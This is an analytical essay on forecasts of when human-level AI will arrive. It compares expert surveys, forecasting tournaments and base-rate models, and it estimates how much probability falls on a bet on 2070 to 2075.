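# When Human-Level AI Will Arrive, and the Case for Betting on 2070 to 2075

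## What counts as human-level AI and how its date is forecast

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people do. There is no agreed test for it, and researchers have been guessing at its date for over fifty years. In 1973 the British AI researcher Donald Michie published a poll of sixty-seven computer scientists on how long it would take computers to reach adult human intelligence (recounted in Müller and Bostrom, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, 2016). Published forecasts now range from 2027 to well into the next century, and a minority of experts answer "never".

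One possible forecast for the arrival of human-level AI is 2070 to 2075, counting all six calendar years. No well-known wager names exactly that window, but some dates in expert surveys fall in or close to it. Two people could read the same survey and place very different bets. How good a bet on 2070 to 2075 is depends on what counts as human-level AI and on what a forecaster means by giving a date for it.

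### Four tests for human-level AI

Müller and Bostrom, two philosophers then at Oxford, surveyed four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. They wanted a term without existing connotations, so they coined "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) for a machine that can do the work of "most human professions" at least as well as a typical person. One expert replied that they could not say what a typical human is. Müller and Bostrom also conceded that perhaps they should have specified "most", which could mean most existing professions or the professions that most working people do.

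A decade later Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed respondents using a stricter definition of HLMI, under which it arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Another question covered "full automation of labor", which arrives when someone could build machines to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both questions excluded work for which being human is itself the qualification, such as sitting on a jury. Both also concerned feasibility, so a machine counts even if nobody has installed it.

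Because the two tests share a label, it is easy to attach the wrong definition to a date. Even *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, at one point attaches Müller and Bostrom's "most human professions" to the dates that Grace and colleagues collected for "every task".

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, uses a definition of AGI that excludes physical work. The institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, industry leaders and forecasters with strong records. LEAP defines AGI as a system on the market that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional, someone better than nine in ten people in the same job, in every mainly non-physical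 occupation. The system has to do this on only 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in each job, and it may cost up to five times as much to run as the human labor.

| Test | Work covered | Human benchmark | Price limit | Machine that does all office work but no plumbing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, 2012–13 survey | Most professions | Typical human | None | Depends on "most" |
| HLMI, 2023 survey | Every task | Human workers | Cheaper than people | Fails |
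| Full automation of labor, 2023 survey | Every occupation | Human workers | Cheaper than people | Fails |
| AGI, LEAP 2026 | 90% of non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | 90th-percentile professional | Five times human cost | Passes |

Suppose a company sells the machine in the last column for half an office worker's wage, and it outperforms nearly every professional at desk work but cannot fit a pipe. LEAP's panelists should call it AGI. It falls short of Grace and colleagues' definition of HLMI because plumbing is a task, and of their definition of full automation of labor because plumber is an occupation. Whether it meets Müller and Bostrom's definition depends on whether one counts professions or workers, since desk jobs might make up more than half of a list of professions without employing more than half of all workers.

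If the machine cost three times a human wage, it would still be AGI under LEAP's definition but would no longer meet Grace and colleagues' standard, even for desk work. If the company instead kept the machine in its laboratory, LEAP's definition would exclude it because it would not be commercially available, whereas Grace and colleagues asked only about feasibility.

Luke Muehlhauser, in a 2016 study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, treated these conditions as adjustable. One version of his definition required a machine to match the median paid worker in 95 percent of the occupations on the US government's list, after at most six months of training and at up to 10,000 times the cost of a human. Someone worried about jobs might prefer 70 percent of occupations, a year of training and the same cost as a human. Someone worried about losing control of AI might choose a few occupations,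 such as AI research and computer security, and ignore cost. Muehlhauser also noted that a machine that reaches human level at the last occupation on the list will probably be far beyond human level at most of the others. A date in the 2070s for "every occupation" is therefore consistent with a much earlier date for a machine that can do office work.

The 2023 survey shows how much the wording matters. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of machines that can do every task by 2047, but a 50% chance of machines that can do every occupation only by 2116. The gap is odd because an occupation looks like a bundle of tasks, or one complex task. Grace and colleagues do not know the reason for it. They note that only the HLMI question, which asked about tasks, told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption, and that the group asked about occupations had first thought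 through particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver. Respondents may also have pictured physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks", or may have answered about adoption despite the instructions. If the two questions describe the same event, at least one of the answers is badly off. The 2070 to 2075 window lies between them.

Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is deployed in widely used products, and when it measurably changes the economy or security. Sector-wide productivity gains from electricity came two to four decades after American factories first adopted it. Software spreads faster, so the lag for AI could be much shorter. Still, a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs before 2045 could both be right.

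### A timeline is a probability distribution

Some forecasters survey researchers, while others run websites or tournaments that pool many people's predictions and score them afterwards. Modellers project when the computing power for training AI will reach an estimate of what human-level performance requires, or extend a trend in measured ability. All of these methods are structured, with fixed questions, stated rules and recorded probabilities. A personal bet is cruder, usually involving just two people, one date and a stake.

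A careful forecast gives a probability distribution over the date when the milestone will arrive, called a timeline. Forecasters usually report a few points on it. The 10 percent date is the year by which the forecaster thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the milestone will have arrived. The 50 percent date, also called the median date, and the 90 percent date are defined the same way. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the median answers for these three dates were 2022, 2040 and 2075.

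The dates are unevenly spaced, with eighteen years between the first two and thirty-five between the last two. Most AGI timelines have this long right tail. Arrival cannot come before the day of the forecast, but it has no latest possible date, and a missing idea, a war or a ban could each add decades. Müller and Bostrom let respondents choose any year up to 5000, and a few very late answers raised the mean 50 percent date to 2081, forty-one years after the median. Even that mean excludes everyone who ticked "never", as 28 of the 170 respondents did for the 90 percent date. Forecasters tend to quote the median because it is much less sensitive to such answers.

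Crowd forecasts also spread further after the median than before it. Anthony (2020) put the question *When will the first general AI system be devised* to users of the forecasting site Metaculus. In late October 2025 their median was June 2033, and the middle half of the distribution ran from October 2028 to June 2045, from less than five years before the median to twelve years after it.

Grace and colleagues turned their survey into a single curve by collecting three pairs of year and probability from each respondent, fitting a gamma distribution (a standard smooth, lopsided curve) to each set of three, and averaging the curves. Half of the respondents were given probabilities and asked for years, and the other half were given years and asked for probabilities. The two versions should agree, but the median date for HLMI was 17 years away when the probabilities were fixed and 34 years away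 when the years were fixed. Grace and colleagues did not know which version was more accurate, so they weighted them equally.

Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the same answers in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, merging the questions on tasks and occupations and taking the median of the individual curves, where Grace and colleagues had taken the mean. The resulting forecast gives a 20 percent chance by 2048, a 50 percent chance by 2073 and an 80 percent chance by 2103. The median date of 2073 falls inside the 2070 to 2075 window, but it depends on merging two questions whose separate answers are about seventy years apart. Adamczewski recommends reporting at least two points instead of the median alone, so that readers see the spread.

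### Dates with an "if" attached

Some published dates are conditional. The median LEAP expert gave an 80 percent chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panelists will agree that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, panelists gave a 25 percent chance that it happens by 2039, 50 percent by 2050 and 75 percent by 2065. The 2050 median therefore applies only if AGI comes this century.

If one treats the panel's median answers as the beliefs of a single person, multiplying the conditional probabilities of 25, 50 and 75 percent by 0.8 gives unconditional probabilities of 20 percent by 2039, 40 percent by 2050 and 60 percent by 2065. The unconditional probability reaches 50 percent when the conditional probability reaches 62.5 percent, because 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. A straight line between 2050 and 2065 puts that point at about 2057 or 2058, seven or eight years after the conditional median.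 The gap is far larger for a more doubtful forecaster. Someone who sees only a 45 percent chance of AGI before 2100 could share the conditional median of 2050 and yet have no unconditional median this century.

Some forecasts also depend on conditions that are easier to miss. Müller and Bostrom, like Grace and colleagues in their HLMI question, told respondents to assume that scientific activity continues "without major negative disruption". In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect an AI system in 2027 that could replace a company's whole human research staff, assuming nobody deliberately slows development substantially. Bettors who think a disruption or slowdown is likely should move such dates later, because an ordinary bet has no exception for delays caused by wars or treaties.

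### Three bets on the same six years

A bet also needs a rule and a judge to settle who has won. In the LEAP question, the panelists are the judges, so its dates refer to when they agree that human-level AI has arrived, which could be some years after it does. Even with the test and the judge fixed, "2070 to 2075" can mean three things.

The bet can mean that AGI is nearly certain to have arrived by the end of 2075, in which case AGI next year would win it. A reader could take this bet directly from Müller and Bostrom's survey, in which the median date respondents gave for a 90 percent chance was 2075. But the claim is bolder than it looks, because on the unconditional LEAP figures the chance of AGI by the end of 2075 is only between 60 and 80 percent.

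It can also mean that the median date lies in the window, as in Adamczewski's merged curve. Someone who holds this view thinks AGI is only slightly less likely to arrive before 2070 than after it. Arrival in 2045 would count against the view but not refute it, because they could have given AGI a chance of nearly one in five of arriving that early.

The third meaning is that AGI will arrive inside those six years. This is a much stronger claim, because arrival in 2069 or 2076 would make it false. Adamczewski's curve has 30 percent of its probability between 2048 and 2073 and another 30 percent between 2073 and 2103, or a little over 1 percent a year. Spread evenly within each stretch, that leaves 6 or 7 percent for the whole window, though a curve with a sharper peak would put more there. Even someone who accepted Adamczewski's curve, including its median date, should want odds of about fourteen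 to one before betting that AGI will arrive between 2070 and 2075.

### Four positions on the date

Some forecasters expect AGI within the next few years. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Others expect AGI around the middle of the century, where both the conditional and unconditional LEAP medians fall. A third position puts the median date in the 2070s, roughly where the Metaculus median stood in 2020, according to Sarma and colleagues, before it moved to about 2033 by early 2026. Others expect AGI after the 2070s or never. When asked for the year by which the chance would reach 50 percent, 4 percent of Müller and Bostrom's respondents chose "never".

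## Surveys and tournaments that point to mid-century or the 2070s

Several well-known forecasts contain a date in the 2070s, but only one survey of experts seems to have produced a median there. In 2018 Gruetzemacher and colleagues surveyed 164 people at three AI conferences. *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015), a running list from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, gives their median dates for a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of human-level AI as 2046, 2074 and 2117. The other surveys on the list that asked for the date of a 50 percent chance had earlier medians, starting at 2035. A 2005 survey that asked for a predicted date without probabilities had a median of 2085. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* gives the 2018 survey's median as 2068, which would put it before the 2070s.

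The other dates in the 2070s are derived from forecasts rather than reported directly. One comes from quoting a 90 percent date as if it were a median. Others come from merging two survey questions or interpolating between forecasts for 2050 and 2100.

### A 90 percent date that looks like a median

The median respondent in Müller and Bostrom's poll gave human-level AI a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2040 and a 90 percent chance by 2075. The respondents came from four quite different groups: attendees of a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, attendees of two 2012 conferences on artificial general intelligence, members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, and the hundred most-cited living authors in AI. Of the 549 people invited, 170 (31 percent) replied.

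| Group | Replies | 10% date | 50% date | 90% date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory conference | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| AGI conferences | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Greek AI association | 26 of 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| Most-cited authors | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

The 2075 date combines 90 percent dates that range from 2065 to 2093. No single group gave 2075, and the result depends on who replied. People from the AGI conferences supplied 72 of the 170 answers, and the combined median of 2040 is the same as theirs, eight to ten years earlier than any other group's. Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted those conferences, and they describe the participants as committed to the view that AI research should return to general intelligence. AI Impacts points out that people who join a project tend to be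 the ones who think it will succeed, although they may also know the most about it. The philosophers leaned towards scepticism, since many were critical of claims of easy progress.

The 90 percent date of 2075 leaves out the 28 people who ticked "never" at that mark. If "never" counts as later than any year, the median of all 170 answers falls about 60 percent of the way through the 142 named years, ordered from earliest to latest, instead of halfway. The 90 percent date would then be later than 2075, perhaps much later, because the later answers are far apart.

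The audience at a 2006 Dartmouth conference, held fifty years after the meeting that gave AI its name, was much more doubtful. The organisers asked when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of 123 votes, 41 percent were for "more than 50 years" and another 41 percent for "never". The votes for "more than 50 years" offer expert support for a date after 2056, which the 2012–13 poll does not. Müller and Bostrom, who first published these results, also cite a 2011 survey at an Oxford conference, where the median date for an even chance of human-level AI was 2050.

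### Three surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts has a better claim to represent the field. In 2023 Grace's team wrote to about 20,000 researchers, everyone they could reach who had recently published at six leading AI venues, and 15 percent replied. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that the team kept the invitation vague about the topic and paid participants so that people with strong opinions wouldn't dominate. Still, researchers who took their first degree in Asia were 84 percent as likely as the average invitee to respond, and they expect HLMI sooner, so a representative sample would probably have given slightly earlier dates.

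The team had asked nearly identical questions in 2016 and 2022, which makes it possible to follow opinion over time.

| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance of machines that can do every task | 50% chance of machines that can do every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

In all three surveys, the date for tasks falls before the 2070s and the date for occupations falls long after them. The date for tasks moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by thirteen years between 2022 and 2023, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. The date for occupations moved 28 years later and then 48 years earlier. A forecast that can shift that much in about a year is weak support for betting on a particular six-year period.

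The surveys only partly fit an old complaint, mentioned by Müller and Bostrom, that predictions of AI cluster around 25 years ahead no matter when they are made. Müller and Bostrom's own median was about 27 years away and the 2023 survey's date for tasks was 24 years away, but the surveys in between put the same milestone 45 and 37 years away.

AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024. The subtitle of its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". If "sooner" refers to the dates, the 2023 figures are already out of date as a measure of opinion in the field. The best-documented median in the 2070s still comes from those figures.

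### The same year at 90 percent and at 10 percent

Respondents in 2023 put full automation of labor 69 years after HLMI. The order is as strange as the size of the gap, because if an occupation is a bundle of tasks, full automation of labor should come no later than HLMI.

The raw answers, which Adamczewski gives before fitting any curves, make the conflict clearer. These are the medians, with the number of years respondents gave converted into calendar dates.

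| Question put to respondents in 2023 | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| When will the chance reach 50%? | 2043 | 2093 |
| When will the chance reach 90%? | 2073 | 2123 |
| How likely is it by 2043? | 30% | 2% |
| How likely is it by the last year offered? | 50% by 2063 | 10% by 2073 |

The survey's respondents gave 2073 as the median year by which machines would be 90 percent likely to do every task, but a median probability of just 10 percent that machines would do every occupation by then. Their estimate of the chance of human-level AI by 2073, in the middle of the 2070 to 2075 window, therefore depends heavily on how the question is worded.

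AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, with 1,714 people answering about tasks and 774 about occupations, so differences between the respondents cannot explain the gap between the two sets of answers. Most of the gap must come from the wording or something near it in the questionnaire. Grace and colleagues name two possible causes, and one looks much stronger than the other.

Only the people asked about tasks were told to assume no major disruption to science, but that instruction can explain only a little of the gap. If one person had given both the 30 percent and the 2 percent forecasts for 2043, disruption alone could explain the difference only if that person thought a war, a collapse or something similar was about 93 percent likely to prevent human-level AI by then. Hardly anyone who believed that would give a date for full automation at all.

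The exercise on particular jobs looks like a more promising explanation. Respondents estimated when four jobs would be automated, then had to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated and estimate a date for that too. Someone who has just said that machines will not replace psychotherapists until 2120 cannot consistently say that they will replace all workers by 2050. The people asked about tasks had no such exercise, and they could easily read "every task" as "more or less everything".

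It is hard to say which group to believe. Those who dated occupations had thought about concrete cases first, which counts in their favor. But the exercise also focuses attention on whichever job seems hardest to automate, and a date for that job is a guess about a distant, extreme case. Another set of answers supports the earlier date. Grace and colleagues asked researchers how far their own area had come towards human level since they started working in it. If each area continued at the same pace, the median researcher's area would reach human level in 19 years, or about 2042. That is close to the answer on tasks and far from the answer on occupations, although reaching human level in one research area is easier than reaching it in every area.

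### Merging the two questions

Adamczewski objects that publishing two headline dates lets people choose the one they like, and finds that they have mostly chosen the date for tasks. Grace acknowledged the problem in an early report on the previous survey, *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022). The report gave 37 years until a 50% chance of HLMI, and Grace remarked that this figure was "biasedly not including data" on full automation, which had produced much later dates.

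Adamczewski therefore combines the two questions into a single curve, which has its median in 2073. Adamczewski also takes medians instead of means, and replaces the gamma curves, which often cannot pass through all three of a respondent's points, with flexible curves that can. That last change makes little difference to the result.

Adamczewski has "moderate" confidence that merging is an improvement and "very low" confidence that using the median is. The median is convenient because it gives the same curve whether one takes the middle probability for each year or the middle year for each probability. It also ignores how extreme the outlying answers are. If most people say 2 percent for some early year and a minority says 80, the minority pulls the mean well above 2 percent, but the median stays at 2. In late years, unusually low answers pull the mean below the median. A median curve therefore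 starts lower than a mean curve, climbs faster and puts more of its probability in the middle years.

The 2073 date changes less than one might expect under a different method. In Adamczewski's recalculation of the original mean curves, the task curve is at 80 percent and the occupation curve at 50 percent in 2110, so an equal mixture of the two is at 65 percent. In 2051, the task curve is a little above 50 percent and the occupation curve is at 20 percent, so the mixture is at roughly 36 percent. A straight line between those points crosses 50 percent around 2080, but curves like these flatten as they rise, so the real crossing is probably some years earlier. Either way, giving equal weight to a date in the 2040s and a date in the 2110s produces a median in or near the 2070s.

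Giving the two framings equal weight is reasonable if the merged date is only meant to summarize opinion. Grace and colleagues do something similar when they pool people who named years with people who named probabilities. If the difference between "tasks" and "occupations" is an accident of wording, averaging the two results is fairer than choosing one, and it stops anyone from reporting 2047 as the settled view of the field.

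The 2073 average is much weaker as a forecast to bet on. Averaging the two answers cancels their errors only if they miss in opposite directions by about the same amount, and nobody has shown that the true date is likely to lie midway between them. One wording may have misled people, in which case the other answer is the better guide and the average is worse than either analysis done well. Or the two wordings may describe different events, and 2073 is the date of neither. A bet needs a test, and the survey points to the 2040s if the test is about tasks and to the next century if it is about occupations.

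### The 2022 tournament

A 2022 tournament also points to the 2070s, without relying on merging. The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) brought together 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitics. They worked for four months, first alone and then in teams, with rewards for accuracy and prizes for good written arguments. The organisers could not wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, so for distant questions they used "reciprocal scoring", which rewards forecasters for predicting the answers of other skilled forecasters.

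One question asked how likely Nick Bostrom was to affirm by a given year that AGI exists. Hadshar reports that the median superforecaster said 1 percent by 2030, 20.5 percent by 2050 and 74.8 percent by 2100. The tournament did not ask when the probability would reach 50 percent. If it rises steadily between 2050 and 2100, it gains about 1.09 points a year and reaches 50 percent around 2077.

The straight line is an assumption, but a reasonable one. The same forecasts rise by 0.98 points a year between 2030 and 2050, so there is no sign of a sharp jump that the line would miss. A modestly faster rise in the 2060s would bring the median inside the window.

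A bigger difficulty is that these forecasters gave different answers to questions that sound the same. The tournament also asked when a single system would pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test (in which the judges try to identify the machine), answer expert questions across many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* in at most 100 hours of play. The superforecasters' median for this "advanced AI" was 2060, with a 90 percent interval from 2035 to 2120. An earlier date makes sense because the bar is lower than for AGI.

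The answers to a questionnaire given after the tournament are harder to reconcile with the rest. It defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labor, or an equally profound transformation, and the median superforecaster gave it a 13 percent chance by 2070. The straight line from the Bostrom question gives 42 percent by the same year. The questionnaire had no rewards or teamwork, and 78 superforecasters answered it, compared with about 30 for the Bostrom question. But Hadshar finds their views inconsistent even within the questionnaire. About 26 percent of them gave AGI at least a 50 percent chance by 2070, while 38 percent agreed that AGI "will arise" by the end of 2072, a bigger difference than two more years should make.

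So the wording effect appears among practised forecasters who had spent months on the subject, as well as among AI researchers who filled in a form in 15 minutes. Depending on the question, the 2022 superforecasters' answers could support 2060, 2077 or a date well after 2077.

The experts in the tournament expected human-level AI sooner. Their medians on the Bostrom question were 45.5 percent by 2050 and 85 percent by 2100, and the same interpolation puts the 50 percent mark at 2056. Only 12 to 15 people answered, including specialists in nuclear and biological risk. The five AI specialists among them gave almost the same figures.

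### The panel of April and May 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel a comparable question between April 20 and May 11, 2026. The experts gave an 80 percent chance of AGI this century, and their answers imply a 40 percent chance by 2050 and a 50 percent chance by around 2057. The superforecasters on the panel also gave 80 percent for the century. Assuming AGI arrives this century, their median date is 2047, compared with 2050 for the experts.

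The superforecasters now give a 40 percent chance of AGI by 2047 (0.8 × 50), about twice what their predecessors gave in 2022 for 2050. Their chance of AGI before the end of the century rose only from 74.8 to 80 percent, so most of the increase came from probability previously assigned to the decades after 2050. If the later part of their curve resembles the experts', their unconditional median is now in the mid-2050s, some twenty years earlier than the tournament's 2077.

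The experts' forecasts have barely changed. In the tournament they gave a 45.5 percent chance by 2050 and a median of 2056, and on the panel they gave 40 percent and 2057. This comparison is only rough, because the two groups contain different people and the tests differ. The panel's definition leaves out physical work, and the panelists themselves are the judges. Still, the superforecasters have moved their forecasts toward the experts', which closed the gap that made a date in the 2070s look like the considered view of the best forecasters. The superforecasters had more to correct if Todd (2026) is right, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, that they underestimated the progress of the previous 18 months by more than the experts did.

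In 2022, the 2077 figure was a fair reading of what a careful group believed. Four years later, forecasters picked for the same kind of track record and surveyed by the same institute no longer believe it. This change weakens the figure more than any fault in the interpolation does.

### How much probability falls between 2070 and 2075

The relevant figure for a bet on 2070 to 2075 is each forecast's probability that AGI will arrive during those six years. To calculate it, we take the two published points on either side of the window, divide the difference in probability by the number of years between them, and multiply by six.

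The 2022 superforecasters' figure of 1.09 percentage points a year gives a 6.5 percent chance for the six years from 2070 to 2075. The 2026 experts' unconditional chance is 60 percent by 2065 and 80 percent by 2100. Spread evenly over those 35 years, the 20-point difference is 0.57 points a year, or 3.4 percent for the same window. The same calculation works for the other forecasts.

| Forecast | Median date | Chance of arrival in 2070–2075 |
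|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 2040 | About 7% |
| Grace and colleagues, every task, 2023 | 2047 | About 3% |
| Grace and colleagues, every occupation, 2023 | 2116 | About 3% |
| Adamczewski, merged | 2073 | 6–7% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | About 2077 | 6.5% |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | About 2056 | 4.7% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | About 2057 | 3.4% |

The 7 percent from the 2012–13 poll is probably too high, because the curve was likely already falling by the 2070s. The 3.4 percent from the 2026 panel is probably too low. The panel's figures imply 1.3 points a year between 2050 and 2065, and a smooth curve would not drop abruptly to 0.57. A gradual decline after 2065 would leave nearer 5 percent for 2070 to 2075.

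Under the original method, each of the merged survey's two components puts about 3 percent on the 2070 to 2075 window, so their average is also about 3 percent. Adamczewski's curve gives twice that, mainly because it uses medians, which concentrate probability in the middle of the curve. Adamczewski has very low confidence in that choice. The estimate of 6 or 7 percent is therefore not robust, though the median date of 2073 may be fairly robust.

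No forecast in the table puts more than about 7 percent on arrival in the window, including the two whose medians fall in or beside it. At the 2026 experts' 3.4 percent, a bettor would need odds of about twenty-eight to one to break even, double the odds implied by Adamczewski's curve. The bet would probably lose even if AGI had not arrived by the start of 2070. On the straight-line version of the 2026 figures, the chance of AGI by the end of 2069 is about 62 percent, so the chance of arrival in the next six years would then be 3.4 out of the remaining 38, or 9 percent.

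All of this arithmetic treats a group's median answers as though they were one person's beliefs, which can distort the result. Suppose Ana gives AGI a 95 percent chance of arriving this century and, if it comes this century, a 20 percent chance of coming by 2050. Ben answers 80 and 90 percent, and Carla answers 40 and 50 percent. The median answers are 80 and 50 percent, which multiply to a 40 percent chance by 2050. But the members' own chances by 2050 are 19, 72 and 20 percent, so the median is only 20 percent. The two results differ, even though each member's reasoning is sound, because Ben gives the median answer to the first question and Carla gives it to the second. The LEAP median of 2057 could be off by years in either direction for the same reason, and we would need the individual answers to find out.

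A median also doesn't show whether respondents are split. When Adamczewski plotted the individual forecasts for full automation of labor by 2080 and by 2100, they fell into two clusters, one near zero and the other near certainty. In the merged data, the middle half of respondents gave probabilities of 1 to 60 percent for arrival by 2048 and 25 to 100 percent for arrival by 2103. Many of the people behind the 2073 median expect human-level AI well before 2070, and many others do not expect it until long after 2075.

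## The case for the 2070s or later

The surveys collected dates without the reasons behind them. The simplest reason for a late date is that researchers have been trying to build a general AI since a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956 and, after seventy years, have not succeeded. It therefore seems reasonable to expect many more years of failure.

### Seventy years without success

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace found a way to quantify this kind of reasoning. Suppose someone knows nothing about the universe except that the sun has risen on each of the past N days, and wants to estimate the chance that it will rise tomorrow. Laplace's rule of succession adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record and then takes the share of successes, which gives (N + 1)/(N + 2). After three sunrises, for example, the chance of a fourth is only 4/5.

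For AI, each year since 1956 is a trial, and the end of 2026 brings the count to seventy failures. With the two imaginary trials that makes one success in seventy-two, so the chance of success in 2027 is 1/72 and the chance of failure is 71/72. If 2027 fails too, the chance of failure in 2028 is 72/73, and so on. To get the chance of failure in all forty-nine years to the end of 2075, we multiply forty-nine fractions, and nearly everything cancels:

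71/72 × 72/73 × … × 119/120 = 71/120

That leaves a 49/120, or 41 percent, chance that human-level AI arrives by the end of 2075. The chance that it still hasn't arrived falls to one half 71 years after 2026, so the median arrival date is 2097.

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, ran the same calculation from the end of 2020 for Open Philanthropy. It gave a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2036, which Davidson thought too high. In 1956, before any failures, Laplace's rule would have given a 50 percent chance of success in the first year and 91 percent within ten years. Ambitious research projects hardly ever succeed that quickly. The ten-year figure also depends on the arbitrary length of a trial. It is 83 percent if a trial lasts two years and 99 percent if it lasts a month. By now that choice makes almost no difference (counting 840 failed months also gives 41 percent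 by the end of 2075), but the rule's high starting estimate still inflates the result.

To fix this, Davidson bases the chance of success in the first year on other projects, instead of using the rule's value of one half. If that chance is 1 in X, then after n years of failure the chance for the next year is 1 in (X + n). Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) lists the comparisons, which include technologies that a serious scientific field set out to build, inventions that transformed work and society, and mathematical conjectures. Davidson considers all of this evidence weak, and favors a first-year chance between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, with 1 in 300 as the central estimate. Extending the calculation to the end of 2026 gives these results.

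| Chance of success in the first year | Chance in 2027 | Arrival by end of 2075 | Arrival in 2070–2075 | Median year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 1 in 72 | 41% | 3.1% | 2097 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 170 | 22% | 2.2% | 2195 |
| 1 in 300 | 1 in 370 | 12% | 1.3% | 2395 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,070 | 4% | 0.5% | 3095 |

On the central estimate, seventy years of failure have lowered the yearly chance of AGI only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 370, so nearly all the pessimism comes from the starting assumption. Davidson likewise argues that a very low forecast has to come from a belief, formed before any AI research, that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years. People who cite the long record of failure therefore need a separate reason to think the problem was that hard. One of Davidson's comparisons suggests it was not. Eleven ambitious technologies took a median of 75 years to complete,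 and 75 years from 1956 is 2031. That list may make research look faster than it is, though, because it leaves out projects that nobody has finished.

Counting calendar years also treats 1975 as equal to 2026, even though far more people work on AI in 2026 and have vastly more computing power. Davidson therefore also tried counting each 1 percent rise in the total years researchers have spent on AI as a trial, and each 1 percent rise in the most computing power used to develop an AI system. With the compute measure, a year in which the record doubles counts as seventy trials, and a year in which it grows by 3 percent counts as three. Davidson's central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 is 4 percent with calendar years, 8 percent with researcher-years and 15 percent with compute. Davidson gave each of the three measures 30 percent of the initial weight, left 10 percent for the possibility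 that AGI cannot be built, and arrived at 8 percent by 2036. Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* puts the same curve at 13 percent by 2060 and 20 percent by 2100.

Karnofsky concludes from this that nobody should be too surprised if such AI comes soon, because the field is young and investment is rising fast. The same curve could also support a very late date, since it leaves an 80 percent chance of no AGI this century. It offers little support for the 2070s, with about a 1 percent chance that AGI arrives between 2070 and 2075. The trials are concentrated in the years when research and compute grow fastest, so the cumulative probability rises by about half a percentage point a year until 2036 and by less than a fifth of a point a year after 2060. Davidson acknowledges that the method could not represent a belief that AGI will probably come between 2050 and 2070.

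Laplace's original version gives a date in the 2070s only if the start date is moved. The median is always one year further in the future than the start is in the past. Davidson also considers a start in 2000, about when computing power comparable to a brain's became affordable, which gives a median of 2053. A median between 2070 and 2075 requires a start between 1978 and 1983, and no event in those years is a better candidate than the Dartmouth workshop for the beginning of AI research.

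One reader's comment on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* rejects the whole approach because a "first trial" at AGI has no clear meaning and could not determine every later one. Davidson answers that the trials are a convenience. Choosing a first-year chance amounts to choosing a probability distribution over the total effort AGI will take, and one could choose that distribution without imagining any trials.

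The method's more important limitation is that it ignores what AI systems can do. Davidson designed it for someone who went into isolation in 1956 and has since heard only how much effort went into AI each year and that AGI has not arrived. In 2021 Davidson thought this omission made the method's near-term figures too high, because the best systems were nowhere near AGI. It now probably makes them too low. Wiblin (2026) reports in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that the best models often complete software tasks that would take a person 12 to 24 hours. The base rate is a reasonable starting point, but it cannot outweigh direct evidence of what current systems can do.

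### Abilities that current systems lack

Looking at current systems can also support a late date, because they still lack some abilities that ordinary workers have. Many researchers doubt that today's methods will supply those abilities. In a survey for AAAI (2025), a report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76 percent of 475 respondents thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current AI approaches would yield AGI. Of the respondents, 67 percent were academics and 19 percent worked for companies, as Van der Weij notes in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*. Francesca Rossi, the association's outgoing president, led the report, which covers 17 topics (listed in AIhub's *AAAI 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research* (2025)).

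The respondents seem to have had something different in mind. The Decoder, a news site, reported that 60 percent expected at least half of the methods needed for human-like thinking to be symbolic, meaning that they use explicit rules and facts instead of patterns learned from data. It also reported that the association found current systems weak at long-term planning, continuous learning and understanding the real world.

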